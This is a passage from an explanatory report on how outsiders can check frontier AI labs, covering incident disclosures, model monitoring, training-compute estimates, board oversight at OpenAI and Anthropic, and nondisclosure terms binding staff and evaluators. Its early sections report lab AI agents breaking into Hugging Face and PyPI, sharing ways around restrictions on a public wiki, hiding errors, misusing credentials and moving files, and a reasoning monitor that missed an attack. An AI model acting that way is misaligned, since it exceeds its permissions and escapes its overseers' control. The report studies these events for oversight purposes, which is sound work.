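Most of these disclosures can be traced to one victim, Hugging Face, which caught the intruders and so helped OpenAI understand its own alarm. OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search, and Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July. Irregular says the labs concerned knew by the end of that month. If Hugging Face had been as inattentive as the companies that Claude entered, the public might have heard about these cases much later, if at all. The number of incidents a lab has disclosed also depends on how hard it looked, so a lab that has disclosed none may have better-behaved models or may never have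 searched.

### What outsiders could have found for themselves

In *Who checks what AI can do?*, an editorial in *Science*, the computer security researcher Thorsten Holz credited the labs for reporting the incidents but pointed out that outsiders had "no way to discover, reproduce, or verify what had happened". Freedman and Hadfield (2026) drew a similar conclusion in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*. The gap they describe is real, though they were arguing for a bill that would license independent bodies to check the labs.

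Holz is right about reproduction. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model that led the attack on Hugging Face, so nobody outside the lab can rerun the experiment. Anthropic published the transcript of the PyPI case but withheld the others to protect the victims. Verification required access from the labs, which both gave METR.

Outsiders have sometimes discovered agent activity. Hugging Face found the break-in without help but could not tell whose agents were responsible. In September, Sydney Von Arx and three colleagues reported in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* that they had found about 18,000 posts on a small German wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had used the site to share answers to web-search tasks and ways around the restrictions on them. The researchers think that these agents were a different group from the one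 that attacked Hugging Face, and that OpenAI had noticed the activity and kept quiet about it.

The German wiki incident shows the current limits of outside detection. OpenAI agents posted on a page that anyone could read, yet their posts from May and June went undetected until late August, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*. Outsiders could not have found the similar messages that agents left on OpenAI's own servers.

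The labs now promise to report more. On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six further incidents and a new process for reporting safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). All six involved unreleased models, whose actions included hiding errors, misusing credentials and moving files online (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*). Anthropic is also setting up regular reporting, with criteria for what it will publish and when. These promises make a lab's silence slightly better evidence that it has nothing to report, because a lab that breaks its promise has more to lose if the facts come out.

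OpenAI has also tightened its internal rules and now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or in a test. After the most severe alerts, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An auditor could use the logs to check whether staff follow this rule, as with the two-person rule for copying weights, but outsiders have only OpenAI's description of it.

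### What insiders miss, and what they fear

A lab's own staff can also have trouble seeing what a model is doing. Anthropic acknowledged in September that its pre-release tests had not revealed misbehaviour as serious as that in the break-ins. It also tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact on the cases it had studied. These missed the PyPI attack because Mythos 5's written reasoning led them to treat the setting as simulated and the actions as harmless. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour.

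Faults in training can also go unnoticed at first. Anthropic says that by spring 2026 it was producing training environments (the tasks and settings in which its models practise) faster than it could check them. A fraction of training runs had also accidentally used the model's chain of thought, which Anthropic tries to avoid because it may teach a model to hide its real reasoning. In April the company froze changes to the environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of those in use for faults. Staff sometimes dismissed automated monitors' warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Testing the finished model does not reveal which environments shaped it.

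In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (24 November 2026), Axios reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. According to the report, both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, and others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

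OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back. Outsiders cannot judge from either reply how powerful the models are or how badly the tests went. "Many employees" could mean a few dozen people or most of the research staff. Still, these employees have far better information than any rater, and the break-ins make their worry easy to believe.

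Keeping the strongest models internal would protect the public from customers who might misuse them, but it would do nothing about the dangers that METR and Apollo described in 2025. Outsiders now learn most about a model from its published system card and from testing it themselves, and they would lose both.

### How much computing power a model took

Outsiders often use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a rough guide to how advanced the model is. California's law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Labs rarely publish their models' training compute, so most people rely on estimates.

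Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI models, has two main methods. If it knows the size of a model and of its training data, it can use the approximation

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

The parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of words in the data. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four to adjust the weights afterwards. If Epoch knows about the hardware instead, it can multiply

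chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of training.

For the leading closed models, outsiders often know none of these quantities with confidence. Epoch then has to rely on indirect evidence, such as how a model's benchmark scores compare with those of models whose compute is known.

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the training compute of Claude models have typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms.

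If that is right, the estimates went wrong because the lab had learned to reach a given score with less compute. When a lab needs only a third of the usual compute, anyone who works backwards from its scores will think it used three times as much as it did. Estimates based on hardware can also be too high. In an invented example, an observer knows that a lab had 50,000 chips for 90 days, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, and assumes that they ran at 40 per cent of that speed. The observer would estimate about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, above California's threshold. But if the lab spent half of the time on experiments and failed runs, the final model took only 0.8 × 10^26, which is below the threshold. Outsiders seldom know how a lab divides its chips between one big run and everything else.

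Kaplan's correction is hard to check. Anthropic does not publish the size of its models, and the company has an interest in whether governments regulate by compute or by capability. An auditor with the training logs could check it fairly quickly.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

How much AI speeds up AI research is harder to measure, even for the labs. Much of Apollo's argument depends on the size of this speed-up, because a lab whose models greatly accelerate its research could move far ahead of what outsiders believe possible.

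The share of code that AI writes, the figure labs most often give, does not measure how much AI speeds up research. Suppose that writing code takes 30 per cent of the time in a research project, and that AI makes this part ten times as fast. The project then takes 0.70 + 0.03 = 0.73 of the original time, so research goes about 1.4 times as fast. If writing code takes only 10 per cent of the time, the same tool makes research only about 1.1 times as fast. The rest of the time goes to choosing experiments, waiting for chips and interpreting results, and the share of code written by AI does not measure how much of that work AI has taken over.

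An assessor with access could sample code changes to see what humans contributed, and compare how long similar projects took before and after staff had the newest models. The assessor would still have to estimate how fast the lab would have moved without AI, which no log records.

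## What boards and oversight bodies decide

The chief executive of each lab, who answers to a board of directors, usually decides whether a new model is safe enough for staff to use or customers to buy. Outsiders can learn a lot about how these boards are set up, but very little about what they do.

A lab's legal form, which determines whose interests the directors must consider, is public. The names of most directors and committees are also public, and the voting rights of different shareholders often are too. Outsiders seldom know whether directors saw full test results or only highlights before a release, what they asked, whether anyone objected, or whether an objection ever caused a delay. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law, said it is hard to know how well such a company is governed because the law requires it to publish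 so little.

Under OpenAI's formal rules, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, but the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates decides whether to release it. The Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company, can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. OpenAI accepted that arrangement in an October 2025 memorandum with California's attorney general. Outsiders can therefore know who may overrule whom at OpenAI without knowing whether anyone ever has.

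### A veto that nobody has seen used

Suppose a committee has had the power to stop releases for three years, and the public has never heard of it doing so. Executives may know the committee is strict and fix problems before bringing it a model. The committee may have sent some models back in private. Or it may have approved everything, because it saw only favourable summaries or because its members expected to lose a fight with the chief executive. Outsiders cannot tell which of these happened, because in every case they see new models come out and hear nothing about the committee.

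Even a strict committee would rarely produce a public veto. If it blocked one release in fifty, for example, and half of those decisions became known, each release would have a 1 per cent chance of producing a public veto. The chance of seeing none over ten releases would be 0.99^10, or about 90 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for a powerless committee. An observer who started out 50 per cent confident that the committee had real power would still be about 47 per cent confident after ten releases without a public veto.

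It is also hard to tell from the text of a veto how it might fail. The people who hold it may lack the information they need to use it, or others may be able to force them to back down, and OpenAI's board had both problems.

### OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, from the board. In its public statement the board said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave no examples. Investors pressed for Altman's return, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. On 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman, and most of the directors behind the dismissal left.

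OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss the company's chief executive, but when it did so in November 2023, he was reinstated within a week. Nobody could have learned from the company's charter a month earlier that the board would be unable to make a dismissal last. The reasons for the dismissal took much longer to emerge.

| What happened | When | When the public learned of it | How |
|---|---|---|---|
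| The board dismissed Altman for a lack of candour | 17 November 2023 | The same day | The board's statement |
| A law firm reviewed the dismissal | December 2023 to March 2024 | 8 March 2024 | OpenAI's summary |
| Directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter | November 2022 | May 2024 | A former director's interview |
| A test of GPT-4 went ahead without safety approval, and nobody told the board | Late 2022 | The board's side of it in March 2025 | A press report |
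| A co-founder sent directors a 52-page memo about Altman | Autumn 2023 | Details in November 2025 | Testimony in a lawsuit |

A special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023 to review the events. The firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. On 8 March 2024 OpenAI announced that the review was complete, that the board had full confidence in Altman and Brockman, and that Altman would rejoin the board. OpenAI published a short summary but not the report, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted.

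According to the summary, the old board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down. WilmerHale found that concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, finances or statements to investors and customers had not led to the decision. It found that the directors had acted within their powers, but in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond. The firm also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

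According to the summary, WilmerHale concluded that the statement of 17 November accurately recounted the board's decision and reasons. Readers can learn from this what the directors believed, but not whether Altman had misled them. The summary mentions management and governance issues that people had raised with the old board but describes none of them. A board can also lose trust in a chief executive because of what it hears about safety procedures, even if it doesn't think any particular product is dangerous.

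A decent argument for publishing only a summary is that witnesses, many of whom still worked at OpenAI, may speak more freely if their words stay private. But the summary came from a committee that had just recommended keeping Altman, and outsiders could not compare it with the full report.

Helen Toner, one of the directors who had left, said in a May 2024 podcast interview that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes. Bret Taylor, the new chair, responded by pointing to WilmerHale's findings. Exit agreements had discouraged many former employees from speaking at all.

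In March 2025 the journalist Keach Hagey also reported in *The Wall Street Journal* that Altman told the board in late 2022 that an internal safety body had approved three new features of GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that it had approved only one. According to Hagey, Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in India around the same time without that body's approval. The independent directors found out when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a board meeting, so they could hardly have objected to the test before then, whatever their legal powers.

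### What came out in Musk v. OpenAI

Some of the best evidence about Altman's dismissal came from a lawsuit over a different matter. Elon Musk, who had put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years, sued in 2024 over its shift towards making money. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had voted to dismiss Altman, testified under oath in the case in October 2025. The transcript became public about a month later, nearly two years after the dismissal.

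Sutskever testified that he wrote a 52-page memo for the independent directors, accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Sutskever sent it by disappearing email because he feared it would leak. Many of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and Sutskever had not checked some of the claims with the other people involved. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, waiting until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman.

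The testimony supports the old board's statement that its concern was candour. It also supports WilmerHale's criticism that the directors did not investigate properly before they acted. But at least one director had long been considering the decision, so the summary's description of it as hurried looks incomplete. Sutskever was also a participant with a reputation to protect, and the memo is evidence of what directors were told but does not prove its accusations.

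The trial did not settle the matter, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The nine jurors reached their verdict on 18 May 2026 after three weeks in court and two hours of deliberation, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. Musk had asked the court to direct $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust and to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The court also dismissed a claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach its charitable obligations.

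Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* reports that jurors never weighed the merits of the case because it was decided on the filing deadline. The case still put private material on the public record, including Brockman's work journals and text messages between Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI* (2026). Musk's lawyers were looking for evidence of a broken charitable promise. If they had sued over the release of a dangerous model, they would have asked for different documents, and the public might now know much more about OpenAI's safety decisions.

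### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gives outsiders much of the power over its board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who are meant to be insulated from any financial interest in the company. The Trust holds a special kind of stock, Class T, which lets it elect directors. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the Trust would at first choose one of the company's five directors and eventually three. The trustees would also receive advance notice of certain important board actions. The board has since grown to seven seats, and the Trust is entitled to fill four of them.

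According to the early descriptions, a supermajority of stockholders could also change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that the details were unclear and that Anthropic had not shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. If the required majority was low enough, investors could take away the trustees' powers as soon as the trustees used them.

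Anthropic described the arrangement as a failsafe for an experimental structure and said the required majorities would rise as the Trust gained power, but it did not give the figures in that account. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reported that some of them were in the company's charter. Amending the charter to modify the Trust also required the votes of at least 75 per cent of the board. That was mildly reassuring, but a separate agreement governed the Trust itself.

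Anthropic's trust agreement was still private in October 2026. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) found nothing in the amended charter letting other shareholders override the Trust without its consent, and concluded that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement. The charter also referred to a private voting agreement, which might limit the trustees' choice of directors.

Public information did show that the Trust had lost its board majority. Jay Kreps, who held one of the Trust's four seats, resigned in May 2026, and the Trust had not filled the seat by 7 October. During those five months, the board had three Trust directors and three others, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break most ties. The Trust could have restored its majority by appointing someone, but anyone who relied on its published right to choose four directors would have overestimated its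 influence at the time.

### What Anthropic's securities filing added

Anthropic published the trust agreement when it prepared to sell shares to the public, three years after the Trust was first publicly described. On 22 October 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, still described the Trust's terms as undisclosed. Four days later, the company filed its registration statement with the trust and founder agreements among 33 exhibits, according to Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026).

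Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also set out new powers for the company's seven co-founders. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* had reported the plan earlier, citing people familiar with it. The founders jointly hold a single Class F share, which carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, including the election of directors whom the Trust does not choose. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the share follows the public shareholders' votes if most of the founders cannot agree. The share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

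Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. If so, the people who can overrule it include the executives it is supposed to check. Early critics had worried mainly about investors. Founders may well care more about the company's mission than investors do, but that is a judgement about seven people's character. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, similarly told Stokel-Walker that the structure is a gamble on the people who serve as trustees.

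The filing also disclosed details about two board committees. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that the safety and risk committee consisted of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Nasdaq's rules exempt Anthropic from having a fully independent nominating committee because the Trust controls a majority of the board. The company used that exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee.

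A securities filing is better evidence than a company's blog post because investors can sue over material misstatements. But the Securities and Exchange Commission does not vouch for its accuracy, and companies may redact some confidential contract terms that are not material to investors. Anthropic redacted large parts of its commercial agreements. Its filing also describes powers in much more detail than it describes their use. Frazier saw no explicit requirement that Anthropic's managers refer to the board a decision on whether to release a dangerous model.

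Since listing its shares on 19 November, Anthropic has had to follow the disclosure rules for public companies. If a director resigns over a known disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices, the company must describe the disagreement, normally within four business days. This rule could reveal a serious dispute over safety much faster than OpenAI's came out. But it doesn't require the company to disclose a disagreement when a director objects, loses the vote and stays on the board.

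The Trust says little publicly, but Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a commentary from the trustees. The commentary gives their opinion of the company, but because it appears in the company's own report, it is weak evidence of how hard they press the company in private.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, whose securities filings cover a vast business, leaving little room for one lab's release decisions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, found it unclear which internal body, if any, could halt a deployment independently of executives. This remained unclear even though Google DeepMind had answered the institute's questionnaire, which asked about its governance. The institute recommended that the lab appoint an executive risk officer, clarify who makes decisions and submit to an independent audit. Outsiders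 at least know which formal powers to ask about at OpenAI and Anthropic.

### What minutes, interviews and observers could show

An auditor could answer many of these questions from a lab's records. Minutes should show when a board discussed a release, who attended and how they voted. But minutes are often brief, and lawyers write them knowing that a court may read them, so the papers directors received before the meeting would probably be more useful. An auditor could compare those papers with the test results staff had on the same day. That comparison could have caught the discrepancy over GPT-4's three features without Toner having to ask for proof.

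To find out whether a committee had ever delayed a release, an auditor could compare planned and actual launch dates and look for the reasons for any delay. Private interviews would help distinguish a committee's objection from an ordinary engineering delay. They might also uncover cases in which executives withdrew a proposal because they expected the committee to reject it. In those cases, the committee would have affected the decision without a vote appearing in the minutes.

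An observer at a board meeting could see how directors reached a decision and whether they pressed for answers. But executives might respond by settling difficult matters in phone calls beforehand, so the observer would also need access to documents and staff.

Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, sits on the foundation's board but not the company's. OpenAI agreed to let him attend the company's board and committee meetings as an observer when the attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed its restructuring in October 2025. Delaware's terms also require OpenAI to give the state's attorney general advance notice of significant governance changes. Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, is another non-voting observer of the company's board, according to Stokel-Walker.

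These arrangements make it harder for the company to keep the safety committee uninformed. They do much less for the public, because Kolter and Christiano are directors of OpenAI's own foundation, not officials of either state. Many of the foundation's other directors also sit on the company's board, and Aprill worries that the potential profits will dazzle them. An attorney general would not learn from notice of a governance change what directors had heard about a particular model. A state-employed observer could find that out and would not depend on OpenAI for a position. The board committees that labs have promised under their agreement with the White House will raise the same question of who outside the company learns what they decide.

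Even with full access, an auditor would struggle to predict whether a committee could stop a release that the chief executive, the staff and the investors all wanted. The directors might not know themselves. WilmerHale found that OpenAI's previous board had expected that dismissing Altman would ease the company's management problems and had not foreseen the upheaval that followed. If an auditor had asked those directors in October 2023 whether they could replace the chief executive, they might have sincerely and confidently said yes, and been wrong.

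## Nondisclosure terms that bind staff and evaluators

Much of what the public knows about OpenAI's board crisis came from two people who had left the company, Helen Toner and Ilya Sutskever. Most other people who have worked inside a frontier lab have never described it in public. Some have no complaints, but others have signed contracts that limit what they may say, and outsiders rarely see those contracts.

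### What the contracts forbid

| Term | What it forbids or threatens |
|---|---|
| Confidentiality agreement | Disclosing non-public information, such as test results, model designs and plans, usually even after the person leaves |
| Non-disparagement clause | Criticising the company, even when the criticism is true and draws only on public facts |
| Clause covering the agreement itself | Revealing that the agreement exists |
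| Equity condition | Losing shares, or the chance to sell them, for refusing to sign or for breaking the agreement |
| Publication terms in an evaluator's contract | Publishing findings before the lab has reviewed them or, in some contracts, approved them |

A former employee who has signed only a confidentiality agreement can call the company reckless, but cannot describe the failed test that led to that opinion. A non-disparagement clause also bars them from voicing the opinion. If another clause makes the agreement itself confidential, they may not even be able to tell a journalist why they won't comment.

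Equity gives these terms much of their force. Labs pay staff partly in shares or similar units that vest, meaning employees earn them by staying for a set time. While a company is private, staff can usually sell only when the company arranges a sale. A company that can cancel vested equity, or exclude someone from those sales, can threaten a former employee with the loss of several years' pay.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

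In mid-May 2024 Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, announced they were leaving. On 17 May the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI's exit papers forbade departing staff to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. The papers also forbade them to acknowledge the agreement. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity.

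Daniel Kokotajlo was one of the few people free to discuss the agreement, because he had refused to sign it. A researcher, he had left OpenAI that April after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly. He expected his refusal to cost him equity worth about $1.7 million, or some 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

Sam Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said the provision should not have been in the papers, he was embarrassed by it, and he had not known about it. On 22 May Piper published documents that made it harder to believe he had not known. Altman had signed the founding papers of the company that held employees' equity in April 2023, and those papers gave OpenAI broad powers to take the equity back. Letters to departing staff gave them 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep their vested units. Altman's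 signature shows that he had the chance to know about the powers, though it does not prove that he did, because chief executives sometimes sign long documents without reading every clause.

On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. It released them from their non-disparagement clauses, except where the company had also promised not to criticise them, and dropped such clauses from its standard exit papers. The reversal took six days. Former staff were still bound by confidentiality, so they could criticise OpenAI but not reveal most of the facts behind their criticism.

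Altman's statement that OpenAI never took back any equity may well be true, but the threat of losing equity could still have kept people quiet. If it did, OpenAI would have had no reason to carry it out.

Anthropic, like OpenAI, had used such terms. At the end of June 2024, Oliver Habryka wrote on LessWrong that Anthropic had asked staff to sign non-disparagement agreements and keep them secret, citing private information that he said he could not share. Days later, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some past agreements had been unclear about whether people could mention them. He said that anyone who had signed one could now say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce it against people who raised safety concerns. An auditor could have quickly found out whether either company used such terms by asking for its standard exit papers.

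### The letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission

Two months after the *Vox* reports, the dispute reached the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces investor protection laws. Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024) described a letter from whistleblowers who said they had filed a complaint. They asked the commissioners to investigate OpenAI's earlier agreements and review its efforts to correct them.

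*The Washington Post*, which had obtained the letter, reported that it alleged OpenAI had made staff waive their right to whistleblower payments and get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. An SEC rule forbids companies to impede people from reporting possible securities violations, including through confidentiality agreements. The waiver matters because the SEC can award a whistleblower 10 to 30 per cent of a large penalty, which may be the only compensation for a ruined career. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms.

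These are allegations. The SEC can act if a company obstructs reports of securities violations or misleads investors about safety, but it has no general power over a company that tests a dangerous model carelessly.

The letter did bring pressure from Congress. On 22 July five senators led by Brian Schatz demanded information about OpenAI's safety work, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following whistleblower disclosure, senators demand answers from OpenAI*. In the letter from the Office of Senator Schatz, they noted that OpenAI required its suppliers to have strict rules against retaliation and channels for reporting concerns, and asked whether OpenAI followed these practices itself. Senator Chuck Grassley sent his own letter soon afterwards, as Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it’s not silencing staff* (2024) reported.

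### Meta's enforcement of a non-disparagement clause

OpenAI gave up its clauses once they became public, but Meta has enforced one. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, signed a severance agreement with a non-disparagement clause when she left the company in 2017. In March 2025 she published *Careless People*, a memoir that strongly criticised the company's leaders. Meta took the case to arbitration, a private alternative to court. The day after publication, an emergency arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting the book and disparaging Meta.

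The arbitrator based the order on the contract and did not decide whether the book was true. The publisher had not signed the agreement, so it kept selling the book, which became a bestseller. In April 2025 Wynn-Williams testified to a Senate subcommittee about Meta's dealings with China. That September, a British member of parliament said Wynn-Williams faced a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. Meta said she had not had to pay anything so far.

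The memoir was mainly about a social network, not AI research. But lab employees can learn from the case that a clause may still bind them eight years after they sign it, and that a company may use it even when that draws more attention to the criticism. Someone with less money, or without a publisher, might reasonably stay silent.

### The dismissals of autumn 2026

Around the end of September 2026 OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI's request. Mikita Balesni had worked on the same investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026), *The Wall Street Journal* first reported the allegation that they had shared confidential information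 with an outside AI safety organisation.

OpenAI has explained the dismissals publicly only in general terms. It said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. It also told *Fortune* that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). On 9 October the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

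The three researchers gave their version in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, which they published on 8 October. In Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny leaking a story about model designs to The Information and say they never believed they were dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Their individual accounts differ:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. The letter says that the company was still writing its rules for the investigation while it was under way, and that he tried to follow them as they stood.
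- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. According to the letter, board members and senior executives knew of this work, and he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
- Wang says the stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

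More details came out later in October. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported that OpenAI suspected the three of leaking model designs to an outside expert over the messaging app Signal. The expert was Ryan Greenblatt, then at the research nonprofit Redwood Research. According to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026), OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that their chats with Greenblatt were set to delete themselves. The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company.

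A leaker would use disappearing messages, but many security-conscious people use them routinely. Deleting the messages also destroys the evidence that might have cleared the researchers or confirmed the accusation.

The two accounts are partly compatible, since Korbak could have broken a rule while talking to METR, even though doing so was his job. OpenAI also had reason to worry about leaks because staff found the hidden recorder that same week, although no one has publicly linked the three to it. But a company that wanted to remove inconvenient safety researchers would probably also accuse them of mishandling information and decline to give particulars. A company with a sound case might withhold details too, to protect the people involved or to prepare for a lawsuit. The public record therefore offers little help in telling a justified dismissal from a pretext.

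An independent investigator would want the rules as they stood that summer, the surviving messages, the findings of OpenAI's inquiry, and a list of other employees who had done similar things and kept their jobs. The list would probably be the most informative. If half the safety team talked to outside researchers over Signal and OpenAI dismissed only three people for it, the company would need to explain why it chose those three.

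OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on Leike and Sutskever's team, in 2024. He had sent the board a memo about weak security. According to Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner said that he received an official warning for the memo, and that OpenAI later told him the memo was why it dismissed him instead of warning him again. He was also accused of a leak, which he said was a document on safety planning that he had shared with outside researchers after removing sensitive material. OpenAI told *The New York Times* that his security concerns had not led to his departure.

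Twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October with 11 sets of questions, including what the three researchers had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. Their letter also cited a report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. According to Constantin, OpenAI did not mention those warnings in August when it answered an earlier letter from Greg Casar, the lawmakers' leader.

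### How contracts limit what evaluators say

Evaluators depend on labs for access, and a lab is unlikely to show an unreleased model to people who might talk about it. METR has been unusually open in publishing its rules for handling confidential information. As of February 2026, METR sorted information into six levels, from public to strictly limited. Only the researchers working on an unreleased model may know which lab made it and what it can do. They refer to it by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even in private conversations where everyone knows its real name. Other METR staff cannot read its output. New employees practise answering awkward questions, and METR keeps a log of slips and near-misses.

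The policy also requires METR's staff to base their comments about labs on public information alone. They may point out that a lab's safety framework lacks a component METR recommends, or repeat a published comparison between two models. Except in an official statement, they should not say that no lab has a system close to performing some task. A listener could take such a remark as a report on unreleased models, and it might in fact be based on knowledge of them.

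METR even warns its staff against confirming that they do *not* have access to something. If they denied having access whenever they had none, and declined to comment whenever they did, anyone could infer from their silence that they had access. The rule protects the labs' secrets only if staff say nothing in both cases, so outsiders cannot infer from their silence that a lab is safe or that METR has never looked at it.

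Labs can also influence more directly what an evaluator publishes. In August 2025 METR released a report on OpenAI's GPT-5, which it had tested before the model's release. METR worked under a standard nondisclosure agreement, but in return for sharing sensitive information for the evaluation, OpenAI also required its communications and legal teams to review and approve the report. METR disclosed this and said that no other report on its website had needed such approval.

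METR's report on GPT-5 concluded that the model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe in the ways METR had examined. The extra information METR received gave this conclusion a stronger basis, but the requirement that OpenAI's lawyers approve the report made it harder to trust. Readers cannot tell from the published text whether the lawyers changed nothing or removed a paragraph that would have worried readers. Because METR disclosed the approval requirement, readers at least know to ask whether anything was changed.

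Later agreements, including those for METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, have given evaluators more freedom, within limits. Apollo Research, which is now assessing OpenAI from the inside, cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### How to read testimony and silence

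These terms affect both what the public hears and whom it hears from. Kokotajlo could speak because he was willing to lose most of his family's money. People who felt less strongly, or who could less afford the loss, signed. In June 2024, current and former lab employees published an open letter asking companies to let staff raise risks without fear of retaliation (The Star, *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks*, 2024). Thirteen people signed it, and all four who still worked at OpenAI did so anonymously.

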